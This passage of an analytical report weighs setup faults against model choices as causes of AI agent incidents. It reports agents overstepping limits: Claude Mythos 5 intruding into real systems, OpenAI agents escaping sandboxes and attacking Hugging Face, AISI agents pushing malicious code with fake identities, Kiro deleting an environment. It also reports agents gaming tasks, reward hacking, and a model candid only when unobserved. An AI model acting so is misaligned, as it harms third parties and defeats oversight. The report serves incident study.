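An analyst can instead record every contributing cause. This identifies more possible remedies, but the shares of incidents attributed to each cause then add up to more than 100%, and there is no clear point at which to stop adding causes. The list also doesn't weight the causes, so a typing error in a prompt looks as important as an open network.

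A counterfactual test removes one suspected cause, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether the harm still happens. It is the only one of these methods that tests the diagnosis, but it has two limits. If the shop had the live address in two settings files and the tests fell back on the second, correcting either file alone would not prevent the harm, so testing one file at a time would wrongly rule out both. If two causes are each necessary, removing either one prevents all the harm, so the test can't show how to divide the blame between them.

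These methods work best together. The full list supplies the candidates, and the counterfactual test removes those that made no difference. A single primary cause is useful for counting if the analyst states the rule for choosing it.

### The GovAI framework

Ezell and colleagues offer a systematic way to draw up the list. They adapted it from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes back from the final mistake. In their method, system factors and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the most immediate causes of the incident. The table applies these three categories to the shop.

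| Group | What it covers | Possible cause in the shop | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | The system prompt tells the agent to run every test without asking. | System prompt, change logs, logs from each part of the harness |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the available information | The settings file points the tests at the live database. | User's request, tool permissions and outputs, state of the database before and after |
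| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, carrying out an action | The agent opened the settings file and overlooked the address. | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

"Cognitive error" describes a visible flaw in what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that agents think like people.

They recommend that every incident report give the exact model and system version, run settings such as the random seed, and each tool's version and capabilities. Developers should also keep more sensitive material for investigators, including every component's inputs and outputs and a record of how the agent gained access to each tool. In the PocketOS case, the access record would show that the token came from an unrelated file, not from the user.

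These records may not last long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, kept nothing for some customers. OpenAI discovered in September a wallet payment that its agent had made in June, so a 30-day log would have been deleted by then.

In the paper's worked example, EchoLeak, public information was enough to identify a possible cause in each group: software that failed to filter the input, a malicious email containing a hidden command, and a model that obeyed it. But it couldn't show whether the model failed to recognise the command as malicious or recognised it and complied anyway. Those two errors would need different fixes.

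Ezell and colleagues' framework does not clearly cover decisions people make while agents are running. Its three groups describe the agent and its surroundings, so a manager's decision to restart a run after an alarm has no obvious place. The aviation system they cite does have separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision.

### The outage involving Kiro

In December 2025, a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused it. The newspaper cited four Amazon employees, according to The Stack. One anonymous source said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", as TechTarget quotes the report.

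Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also stressed that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts.

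These accounts mostly describe different parts of the same sequence of events. The newspaper's source describes what the agent chose to do, and Amazon describes what the permissions allowed. Amazon does not deny in its published statement that Kiro deleted the environment. If its account of the role is right, the case meets the narrow definition of a benign misconfiguration, since the permissions differed from what Amazon expected. That does not establish that the cause was "not AI". The argument that any tool could have done the same shows at most that the role was a necessary cause. To rule out the agent's choice as another necessary cause, Amazon would have to show that an ordinary engineer with the same role would probably have deleted the environment too.

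Amazon has a clear incentive to blame the permissions, because it sells Kiro, runs the service that failed and employs the engineer. Blaming a bad decision by the agent would worry Kiro's buyers. According to Engadget, Amazon charges a monthly subscription for the agent and had set a goal of 80% weekly use. Gizmodo adds that Amazon steered its staff towards Kiro and away from rival products, and that it called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

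Critics can also overstate the agent's role. The flyingpenguin security blog post *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* compares blaming "user error" to calling a car crash "road error". The comparison is fair when applied to the agent's choice. But the post also says the agent misconfigured the production system, whereas Amazon was referring to permissions the engineer already had.

Gizmodo also relays the newspaper's report of an earlier Kiro accident that did not affect a customer-facing service. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both could be right if the earlier accident stayed inside the company. To determine the cause of the December outage, an investigator would need to know the role's intended and actual permissions, the task given to Kiro, and any approval the engineer gave before the deletion.

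### Where users and developers want the fix

Similar disagreements occur in bug trackers, usually with less at stake. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied bugs that appear only when a model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. They found 255 such bugs among 3,037 actively discussed issues for Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI.

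In one incident, a Codex agent created a helper agent and gave it a copy of the whole conversation and a note to treat the next message as its own task. The helper ignored the note, behaved as if it were in charge and tried to create helpers of its own. The model disobeyed an instruction, but the harness had also given it a history full of instructions meant for the first agent. Fixing either the model or the harness could have prevented the loop.

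Users wrote a fix for the harness or complained about it in 168 of the 255 cases (66%), including 5 in which they blamed both the harness and the model. They blamed the model alone in only 7. Developers merged a fix to the harness in 62 cases (24%) and attributed the problem to the model in 39 (15%). In most of the rest, they took part without saying where the fix belonged. When Codex overwrote one user's edits, the user suggested that the harness record file versions and check them before each change. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and wrote, "This needs to be addressed at the model level."

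Direct clashes of this kind were fairly rare. In 19 cases (7%), users wanted a change to the harness and developers blamed the model. These figures are also weak evidence about causes, because people tend to propose repairs they can make. All four projects publish their harness code, so users can patch it, but they can't retrain GPT or Gemini. OpenAI's developers can ask for a better model, while LangChain's have to work with whatever model the customer chooses.

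Bugs in which the model passed malformed or unexpected values to a tool are better evidence that the model and the harness act together. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such bugs ended in a crash. Gemini CLI returned the error to the model for another try, and 13 of its 29 bugs became endless retries. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 produced a raw error message. The harness therefore strongly influenced the result of the same kind of mistake. Few of these results were harmful, but a retry loop around a payment tool could be.

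### Three evaluations that reached the internet

In three sets of incidents from 2026, test agents acted against real systems, but the causes differed. Anthropic's agents found an open network that should have been closed. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI |
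|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Closed until agents exploited an unknown flaw | Open on purpose |
| Other weaknesses in the setup | No stated limits on targets | Impossible tasks, a shared package repository, a restart after an alert | Some faulty task prompts, no monitor built for the test |
| What the agents did | Entered real systems despite signs that they were real | Coordinated with each other and entered Hugging Face's systems | Tried to slip malicious code into a public project |
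| Definition met | Narrow | Wide | Wide, and possibly narrow in some runs |

OpenAI's case began with tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were meant to be isolated. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of METR's findings, agents with an impossible task tried to cheat through an internal package repository, noticed agents in other sandboxes and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The break-out relied on a previously unknown software flaw, which is hard to call a misconfiguration. But the impossible tasks, the shared repository and the decision to restart the evaluation after an alert were weaknesses in the setup.

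Wang and colleagues tested one of these weaknesses. They put 70 agents in separate containers and withheld the decryption key that half of them needed. When a configuration line listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. When the same line listed a read-only copy, none of 70 agents posted. The listed board was therefore a cause of the coordination in this test. The researchers couldn't reproduce the break-out or the attack that followed.

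AISI intentionally gave its agents open access, so that access can't count as a misconfiguration in the narrow sense. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

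AISI found one unintended fault, a misconfigured prompt that in some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks this may have pushed agents towards more extreme methods, but some agents behaved the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed. The wide definition fits better, because AISI ran the test without suitable network limits, live monitoring or an explicit ban on deceiving people.

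The differences between models suggest that the models' choices mattered too. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. This is not a clean experiment, because the faulty prompts may have been unevenly spread and weaker models may have been unable to do as much. Still, open access alone rarely led to such actions.

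### Whether Claude should have stopped

Anthropic changed its diagnosis of its own incidents twice in six weeks, although the facts about the network stayed the same. On July 30, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On August 31, it described a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On September 9, it withdrew the July reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

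The July view had reasonable support. The prompt contained an order to attack something and a false statement that Claude had no internet access. The models also kept working on the assigned exercise. A security contractor who attacked the wrong server under the same instructions would have a fair excuse, at least at first.

That excuse gets weaker as the evidence grows. The July post conceded that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package would probably have alerted a human participant. Forkast similarly wrote in August that the network fault was real but that the models' behaviour complicated the explanation.

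For the September assessment, Anthropic paused copies of the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. The rate later fell close to zero, even though the run had by then produced more signs that the systems were real. The model also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic promised that operators wouldn't see the answer (27% against 13%). When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

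These answers count against the simpler explanation that a false prompt misled Mythos 5 and it then acted sensibly. They don't prove that the model knew what it was doing, because Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the replies, and it found only weak hints when it used tools to read the model's internal state.

The two views are compatible because a sealed network would have prevented the incidents, and a different model might have prevented much of the harm, as the replays described earlier suggest. The misconfiguration was therefore necessary for the incidents, but Anthropic could not show in July that it mattered more than the models' choices.

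Setup faults at an earlier stage may cause some of a model's choices. In August, Anthropic suggested that flawed training environments, in which a model earns rewards by cheating, had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model had not behaved as badly before this training. However, the September assessment found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which did not become more common during the training runs that Anthropic examined. Flawed training falls under Ezell and colleagues' system factors, but it is not a benign misconfiguration as defined here because the fault is not in the setup in which the agent runs.

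### Blaming the basics, the company or the model

Many security practitioners conclude from these cases that somebody skipped ordinary precautions. Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reports that experts saw the larger lesson in operational controls and the management of identities and access. BTW Media identifies one defect common to Anthropic's first three cases, the lack of an independent system to decide whether the agent was allowed to reach a given destination. The security firm noze, in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, accepts the September diagnosis but still advises operators to enforce limits through the network and credentials, because a boundary set only in a prompt is not enough.

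This advice is useful because a sealed network protects against every model, good or bad, and an operator can check the network before the run. The advice explains how the agents got an opportunity, but not why they used it. *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) covers both, tracing all four of Anthropic's incidents to the same misconfiguration and also describing flawed reasoning by the models.

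In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) look further back for the cause, to the people in charge. They argue that words such as "rogue" present a company's decisions as the acts of an uncontrollable machine, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour may end up making the company's defence for it. The word has become common, as in Scientific American's headline *AI agents went rogue again*, which refers to the AISI case, where the institute had chosen to open the network.

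Their best evidence is their timeline of OpenAI's decisions:

- On May 26, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but did not shut them down.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the run could continue.
- On July 5, another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator control of the package repository.
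- On July 7, after partial repairs, OpenAI resumed the evaluation.
- From July 10 to 13, agents from that evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

If OpenAI had kept the evaluation stopped after July 5, those agents could not have carried out the attack the following week. The restart was therefore probably a necessary cause, and an investigation that examined only the agents' reasoning could easily miss it.

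Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they describe model outputs as simply the result of human decisions. That may be a sound basis for legal responsibility, but an engineer still has to know whether to change the network, the prompt or the training. Blaming the model's judgement also doesn't excuse the company that trained it. In the Kiro dispute, calling the cause a "misconfiguration" protected the company more than calling the agent "rogue" would have.

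Others treat the model's choice as the main cause. OpenAI published its cases under the heading of misalignment, and Anthropic wrote in September that Claude should behave well even when other layers of defence fail. The argument for this view is that no operator will find every setup fault, so a model that does harm whenever there is one will do so again elsewhere. This is a good reason to improve models, but it doesn't show that the model was the main cause of a particular incident, because fixing the setup might have prevented that incident just as well.

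### Rebuilding an incident without the suspected cause

ROGUE-AI, a system from Wang and colleagues, tests the counterfactual question by experiment. Software agents carry out most of the work, and a model from a different company reviews each build.

1. An agent finds the most detailed source for an incident and writes down its claim: the task, the environment, the hazard that the report blames, the agent's action and the resulting harm.
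2. Another agent builds an offline version of the incident and a matched control, a copy that lacks only the hazard.
3. Code compares the files, tools and prompts of the two versions. A scripted reckless agent must then cause harm in the incident version and none in the control.
4. Current models carry out the task several times in both versions. Code inspects the final state to decide whether harm occurred, and ignores what the agent reports.
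5. The researchers subtract one harm rate from the other.

For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is

*τ*ₘ = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

Here *h* is the harm, *H* is the hazard, ¬*H* is its absence and "Pr" is probability. "Do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of observing it. This matters because teams that share a database between testing and live use may also be careless about permissions. Comparing real teams would mix up the effects of the two, while the experiment changes only the database.

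In the Replit rebuild described earlier, the task is to repair a broken search during a code freeze. *H* is the tests' use of the live database, and *h* is the loss of its records. Pooled over the tested models, harm occurred in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, so

*τ* ≈ 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

Removing the shared database lowered the probability of harm by about 50 percentage points. Small samples can show a difference by chance, so the researchers also use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of such an uneven split if the hazard made no difference. If 7 of 15 incident sessions and 0 of 15 control sessions had ended in harm, that probability would be about 0.3%.

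The pooled figure hides large differences between models. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeated incident sessions or in 30 control sessions, so its estimated effect is zero. With 60 clean incident sessions, the researchers' method puts the upper limit on its true harm rate at about 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the data in 1 of 3 sessions in the researchers' own harness, but three sessions are too few to conclude much.

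ROGUE-AI cannot settle every dispute. In its cloud rebuild of the Kiro incident, no model, old or new, repeated the reported deletion, so the experiment supports neither Amazon nor its critics. Wang and colleagues point out that reports of such cases describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the builder has to guess, and different builders can guess differently. When another model independently rebuilt 11 incidents, only 6 of its versions agreed with the originals on whether the harm occurred. In addition, 7 of the 108 rebuilds had no control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard, so something else may account for part of the effect measured in those 7.

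The researchers also looked for causes inside individual sessions. They rewound each of 208 sessions that had ended in harm to just before the agent's first harmful action, and had the same model make that decision five more times. Then they repeated this with one change, such as a warning about the hazard or a task that no longer asked for the step. A change counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. They used the neutral note to check whether any added text would have made the model more careful.

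At least one change passed this test in 118 sessions, and two or more passed in 62 of those, so even a single harmful decision often has several causes. In another 42 sessions, the model did harm in at least four of five repeats and no change halved the rate, not even a warning immediately before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of these. A better-informed model would have avoided much of the harm in the 118 sessions, but in these 42 the model's own judgement is the more likely problem.

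### How reliable the labels are, and what 75% means

Most incidents are never recreated, so their causes remain labels assigned from a report. In Wang and colleagues' study, two language models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third, GPT-5.6-luna, settled disagreements.

Raw agreement can make such labels look better than they are. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

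*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across the six kinds of label, the first two models' kappa ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. It was highest on who the attacker was, if there was one, and lowest on whether the agent's decision caused the harm, which is the judgement that matters most when separating the model's part from the setup's.

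GPT-5.6-luna later relabelled the 72 incidents with real-world harm without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them (92%), but because most had no attacker, chance would produce about 74% agreement, and kappa is only 0.68. It chose the same root cause in 55 incidents and a different one in 17, for a kappa of 0.70. This check is not fully independent, because the same model had helped to settle the original labels. One of the researchers also read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the attacker and root-cause labels in all of them. That is reassuring, but agreeing with an existing label is easier than choosing the same one unprompted. Two labellers can also agree on the wrong cause because they read the same mistaken report.

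In the study, differences between the rebuilt incidents explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%. Variance describes how far harm rates differ from each other, so these figures do not mean that the setup causes 75% of the harm and the model 2%.

Suppose researchers rebuild two incidents caused by a shared database, and in both, every model wipes the data in half of its sessions. All the harm depends on a setup fault, but differences between the incidents explain none of the variance in harm because the harm rates are the same. Now suppose each incident instead contains an attacker's hidden instruction, and every model always obeys the one in the first incident and always ignores the one in the second. Differences between the incidents then explain all the variance, although neither incident contains a misconfiguration.

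The real rebuilds differ in many ways, including the task, the tools, the prompt wording and the hazard. In 60 of the 108, the hazard came from an attacker. The 75% therefore covers every difference between rebuilds, and a faulty setup is only one of them.

The models' 2% share depends on which models the researchers chose. All five were current models, and their results agreed on 69 of the 108 rebuilds. In 18 of these, every model caused harm at least once, and in the other 51, none ever did. Older or weaker models later reproduced 23 of those 51 incidents without any change to the rebuild, so including them from the start would probably have raised the models' share. The choice of model can also matter more in a particular incident than it does on average. In the Replit rebuild, GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the database, so the choice of model could determine whether the records survived.

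## Estimating the share of incidents

Between 42% and 86% of harmful agent incidents had no attacker, depending on the collection and what it counts in its total. The share that involved a faulty setup is harder to estimate. No public dataset yet gives a share under the narrow definition, because nobody systematically records what operators intended. Under the wide definition, the available evidence supports rough estimates, mostly somewhat above one half.

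### What the denominators contain

| Collection | Cases in the denominator | No attacker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI | Real-world harm from an action that a language-model agent chose | 62 of 72 | 86% |
| Cyera | Cases "relevant to the enterprise" | 188 of 344 | 55% |
| Agent Incident Registry | All records with realized harm | 87 of 184 | 47% |
| The same, if the system itself acted | Includes physical machines without generative AI | 77 of 124 | 62% |
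| The same, generative AI only | Language-model agents and similar systems | 34 of 81 | 42% |

The ROGUE-AI figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who also left out incidents in which a malicious owner directed the agent. In their full collection, the share of incidents with no attacker is much lower, at 90 of 199 (45%). Besides the 72 incidents, the collection contains 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 incidents from vendors' evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports.

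For the Registry, Kumar and colleagues also count cases in which no agent acted. In 29 of the 184 harmful records the AI was the target, and in 31 a person did the damage by acting on the AI's output. Leaving these out raises the no-attacker share from 47% to 62%. But 43 of the remaining 124 records concern physical machines that work without generative AI, and all 43 are failures without an attacker. These machines are not AI agents in the sense used here, and leaving out their records lowers the share to 42%.

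The Cyera figure is a share of all cases, some of which may not have been harmful. Halamish and Tokarev write that all 188 no-attacker cases did harm in live systems, but they don't describe the other 156. The no-attacker share of harmful cases would be 55% if all 156 were harmful attacks, and higher if some were near misses or harmless flaws. So 55% is a minimum if the 188 cases are sound, but the collection's inconsistent totals give some reason to doubt that they are.

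The fairest comparison is therefore between 62 of 72 (86%) and 34 of 81 (42%). Both counts cover real harm from a generative agent's actions, yet the shares differ by 44 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. The Registry's 81 records include 44 attacks in the wild, while ROGUE-AI's 72 include only 10 incidents with an attacker. Part of the gap comes from the rules for inclusion. Adding Wang and colleagues' 10 attack campaigns to the denominator would lower their share to 62 of 82, or 76%. Much of the rest probably arises because Kumar and colleagues searched security advisories and threat intelligence, which mostly cover attacks.

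### How uncertain 62 of 72 is

Even a perfectly random sample of 72 incidents could give a misleading share by chance. A 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples and shares near 100%, shows how large that error could be. With an observed share *p* = 62/72 ≈ 0.861, a sample size *n* = 72 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

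= (0.888 ± 0.084) / 1.053

or about 76% to 92%.

The labels may also be wrong. When a model labelled the 72 incidents again, its labels differed from the originals in six cases on whether there was an attacker. The reported kappa of 0.68 fits only one split of those six: the model found an attacker in four incidents originally labelled "no attacker", and found none in two originally labelled as attacks. Depending on which labels are right, the number of incidents without an attacker is therefore between 58 (81%) and 64 (89%). Taking the lower Wilson limit for 58 and the upper limit for 64 gives a range of 70% to 94%, which allows for both sampling and labelling error.

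Neither calculation deals with selection bias. The Wilson interval treats the 72 incidents as a random draw from all harmful incidents, but the collection includes only those that somebody published and the researchers found. Relabelling can only correct mistakes about incidents already in the collection, so it doesn't account for those that nobody reported.

The effect of selection is easiest to see in odds. Let *r* be the chance that a no-attacker incident enters the collection, divided by the chance that an attack does. Then

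observed odds = true odds × *r*

The observed odds are 62 to 10, or 6.2. If no-attacker incidents are six times as likely as attacks to become public (*r* = 6), the true odds are about 1.03 and 51% of incidents have no attacker. If they are a third as likely to become public, the true odds are 18.6 and the share is 95%. Nobody has measured *r*. Collecting more incidents in the same way wouldn't correct this bias. A sample ten times as large with the same share would only narrow the interval to 83% to 88%.

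Reports from the same source also tend to resemble each other, so a collection of them holds less independent information than the same number of unrelated reports would. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a different figure, the 24% of generative-agent records with realized harm. The ordinary interval was 20% to 29%, but it widened to 15% to 38% when they resampled whole sources instead of single records.

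### Which incidents become public

Some reporting biases make accidents look more common than they are. Attackers try to avoid notice, and victims can't report a theft they haven't discovered. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Among reports that showed whether the user had noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately and 8% never did. The unnoticed cases typically involved credential theft that security researchers had uncovered. Most people notice a missing database quickly, and journalists like to write about such losses. Halamish and Tokarev admit that their collection favours cases "public and dramatic enough to be reported".

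Other pressures lower the apparent share of accidents. Researchers earn credit for publishing attacks, and 88 of the 89 demonstrations in Wang and colleagues' collection involved an adversary, so a count that mixes demonstrations with real harm will understate that share. Companies can also fix their own bugs quietly, particularly if no customer complained. The public learned of Claude's intrusions only because Anthropic searched its own records.

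Many faults never produce an error message. Among 255 bugs in which a model's response and the harness combined to cause a failure, Chen and colleagues classified 108 (42%) as silent errors, in which the agent seemed to work normally but the result was wrong. That count includes only errors that somebody eventually caught. In the small online shop, an agent that reads last month's price list might undercharge customers for a year without anyone reporting it.

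The net effect probably depends on the type of harm. Public collections probably overrepresent deletions relative to thefts, and underrepresent quiet corruption relative to either. This matters for misconfigurations because a wrong database address tends to cause a deletion, while stale or leaked information can do damage that nobody notices.

### From no attacker to a faulty setup

Some incidents without an attacker happen in correctly configured systems, so even an exact share of no-attacker incidents would overstate the share of misconfigurations. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which the vendor's own infrastructure failed, and some of those would be setup faults. Their rules excluded 45 of their 244 verified incidents, but they don't report how many of these were infrastructure failures.

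Their labels also describe what was wrong with the agent's action, not whether the setup was what its operator intended. The two labels closest to the wide definition are "wrong target", with 23 of the 72 incidents, and "unchecked authority", with 21. Together they make up 61% of the incidents.

This is a rough proxy, and the true share could be higher or lower. If the model's own confusion caused all 23 wrong-target cases, only the 21 unchecked-authority cases would remain, or 29%. Incidents with other labels may also have lacked a safeguard. Wang and colleagues give breaking a code freeze as an example of "instruction disregard", but SaaStr's agent broke its freeze on a database that development shared with the live site. If all 17 incidents of goal overreach and instruction disregard had a similar gap, the count would rise to 61, or 85%. The labels are also uncertain, because the second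 labelling chose a different root cause in 17 of the 72 incidents.

Zhong and colleagues provide better evidence for the wide definition because they recorded every contributing cause instead of choosing one. The harness contributed to 218 of their 290 reports (75%), the model to 168 (58%) and the user's review of the agent's requests to 105 (36%). The counts add up to more than 290 because many reports have several causes.

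Most of the harness causes are weak safeguards. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its shell, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with those tools could still delete it through the shell. In 130, a fixed set of permissions didn't suit the job. Some permissions let the agent damage files it didn't need to change, and others blocked so much ordinary work that users turned the protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. These harnesses mostly worked as designed, so many of the cases fit only the wide definition.

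The 75% covers all the reports, but only 158 of them describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage. Zhong and colleagues don't break down the causes for the 158 alone, but a minimum can be worked out from their totals. Only 72 reports had no harness cause, so at least 86 of the 158 harmful incidents (54%) must have had one. Prompt injection contributed to 21 of all the reports. Even if all 21 were among those 86 incidents, the other 65, or 41% of the 158, had a harness cause and no prompt injection.

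These minimums apply to file access by coding agents and similar tools, and they depend on the labels being right. An AI agent did much of the labelling, and the researchers reviewed its output. The researchers didn't rerun the incidents without the weak safeguard, so saying that it "contributed" is a weaker claim than saying that a correct setup would have prevented the harm, which is the third question in the sorting rule.

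One of Zhong and colleagues' smaller categories comes close to the narrow definition. In 28 reports (10%), the agent lost an explicit user instruction when the harness compacted a long session. They list these under the model's failures, but also point out that even a better model can't follow an instruction it no longer has. Under the definitions used here, the loss is a fault in stored state. Users presumably want their instructions to last, so many of the 28 could be narrow cases, although some may have done no harm.

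Studies that directly separate failures caused by the model from those caused by its software are too small to establish the share of each. Al Hasan and Biswas attributed 6 of 15 failures to the scaffolding, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 20% to 64%. They had also already removed setup errors from the data.

### Twelve real cases under both definitions

The earlier sections described several cases with no attacker in which an agent affected real people's data, money, time or systems. The table below applies both definitions to twelve of them.

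| Case | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club's deleted database | Yes | Yes |
| PocketOS's deleted database | Yes | Yes |
| Claude's intrusions during evaluations | Yes | Yes |
| Yue's deleted emails | Probably | Yes |
| SaaStr's deleted records | Yes by SaaStr's intention, no by Replit's | Yes |
| Amazon's Cost Explorer outage | Yes, if Amazon described the role correctly | Yes |
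| Twelve emails to one customer | Only if the timer fired too often | Yes |
| AISI's agents and the open-source project | Possibly, in some runs | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | Yes |
| The $2,400 cloud bill | No sign of it | Probably |
| OpenAI's agent and the cryptocurrency wallet | Unknown | Probably |
| Boyd's 500 messages | Unknown | Unknown |

Three of the twelve incidents clearly meet the narrow definition and seven more might, so the share is between 25% and 83%. Under the wide definition, it is at least 75%. The evidence that the Amazon outage meets the wide definition comes partly from the company's response. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list kept by the software vendor Oso, reports that Amazon introduced mandatory peer review and tighter permissions after the outage, which suggests that an ordinary check had been missing.

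These shares can't be generalized to all agent incidents, because the cases are well known and most of them were listed because somebody suspected a setup fault. The narrow share is hard to obtain because, even for some of the best-documented incidents, whether they belong in it depends on a log that nobody has published or on whose intention counts.

The share also depends on how incidents are counted. Anthropic's intrusions fill one row, but they were four separate incidents. Counting them separately would raise the share of clear narrow cases from 3 of 12 (25%) to 6 of 15 (40%).

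### Why growth in reports is not a rate

Reports of accidents have grown much faster than reports of attacks. Wang and colleagues list 13 accidents (incidents with no attacker) from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026, while attacks rose from 50 to 59. The monthly rate increased sevenfold for accidents and by about 40% for attacks.

These figures cover all 199 incidents, including 28 from vendors' evaluations, which may not have harmed anyone outside the vendor. The increase would remain without them. Even if all 28 were no-attacker incidents from 2026, excluding them would leave 49, nearly four times the number for all of 2025.

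Calculating an incident rate requires dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use. If people ran ten times as many agents per month in 2026 as in 2025, a sevenfold increase in incidents would mean that the risk per run fell by about 30%. If use only tripled, the risk per run more than doubled. Wang and colleagues have no figures on use, and the other collections don't include any either.

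Reporting changed too. OpenAI set up its disclosure page in 2026, and Anthropic began its large search in July of that year. When a company starts publishing old cases, the number of reported incidents rises even if its agents behave as before.

The increase appears at different times in other collections. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December, which they attribute to agents gaining more freedom to act unattended. That is plausible, but we can't tell from case counts alone whether the cause was more freedom or more users. In Al Hasan and Biswas's GitHub data, the number of failure labels doubled much earlier, from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, then varied between 99 and 182 a month without a steady rise. If each run had suddenly become more dangerous, the increase would probably have appeared in both collections at about the same time.

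Some types of failure may even have become rarer. Al Hasan and Biswas's count of failures labeled as forgotten context peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell every month after that, to 5 in January 2026. They suggest that the decline could be due to models that can handle longer inputs, but too few reports include the model version to confirm this.

### What a denominator adds

Anthropic's July review is unusual because it includes the number of runs. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found unauthorised access to real systems in six of them:

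6 / 141,006 ≈ 4.3 per 100,000

The Wilson interval is about 2 to 9 per 100,000, but it is too narrow because the runs were not independent. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three, or about 2 per 100,000.

The denominator was the set of runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. That set turned out to be incomplete because it left out the run behind the fourth incident.

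Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Seven affected runs in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure. The rate is lower because most of the larger set offered little opportunity for this kind of intrusion, not because Claude had become safer. The set included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as training environments and logs from helper agents.

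A more useful calculation separates how often the fault occurs from what the model does when it meets it. For harm that can't happen without the fault,

P(harm) = P(fault) × P(harm | fault)

Suppose one run in 10,000 has an open network and a task that can't be solved within the permitted systems, and the model does serious harm in 80% of such runs. The overall rate is then only 8 per 100,000, which obscures how often the model does harm when the fault appears. The 80% is roughly the figure for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated exercises. At the figure of about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the overall rate would be about 3 per 100,000 with the same number of faulty runs. Checking the network before each run would reduce the number of faulty runs.

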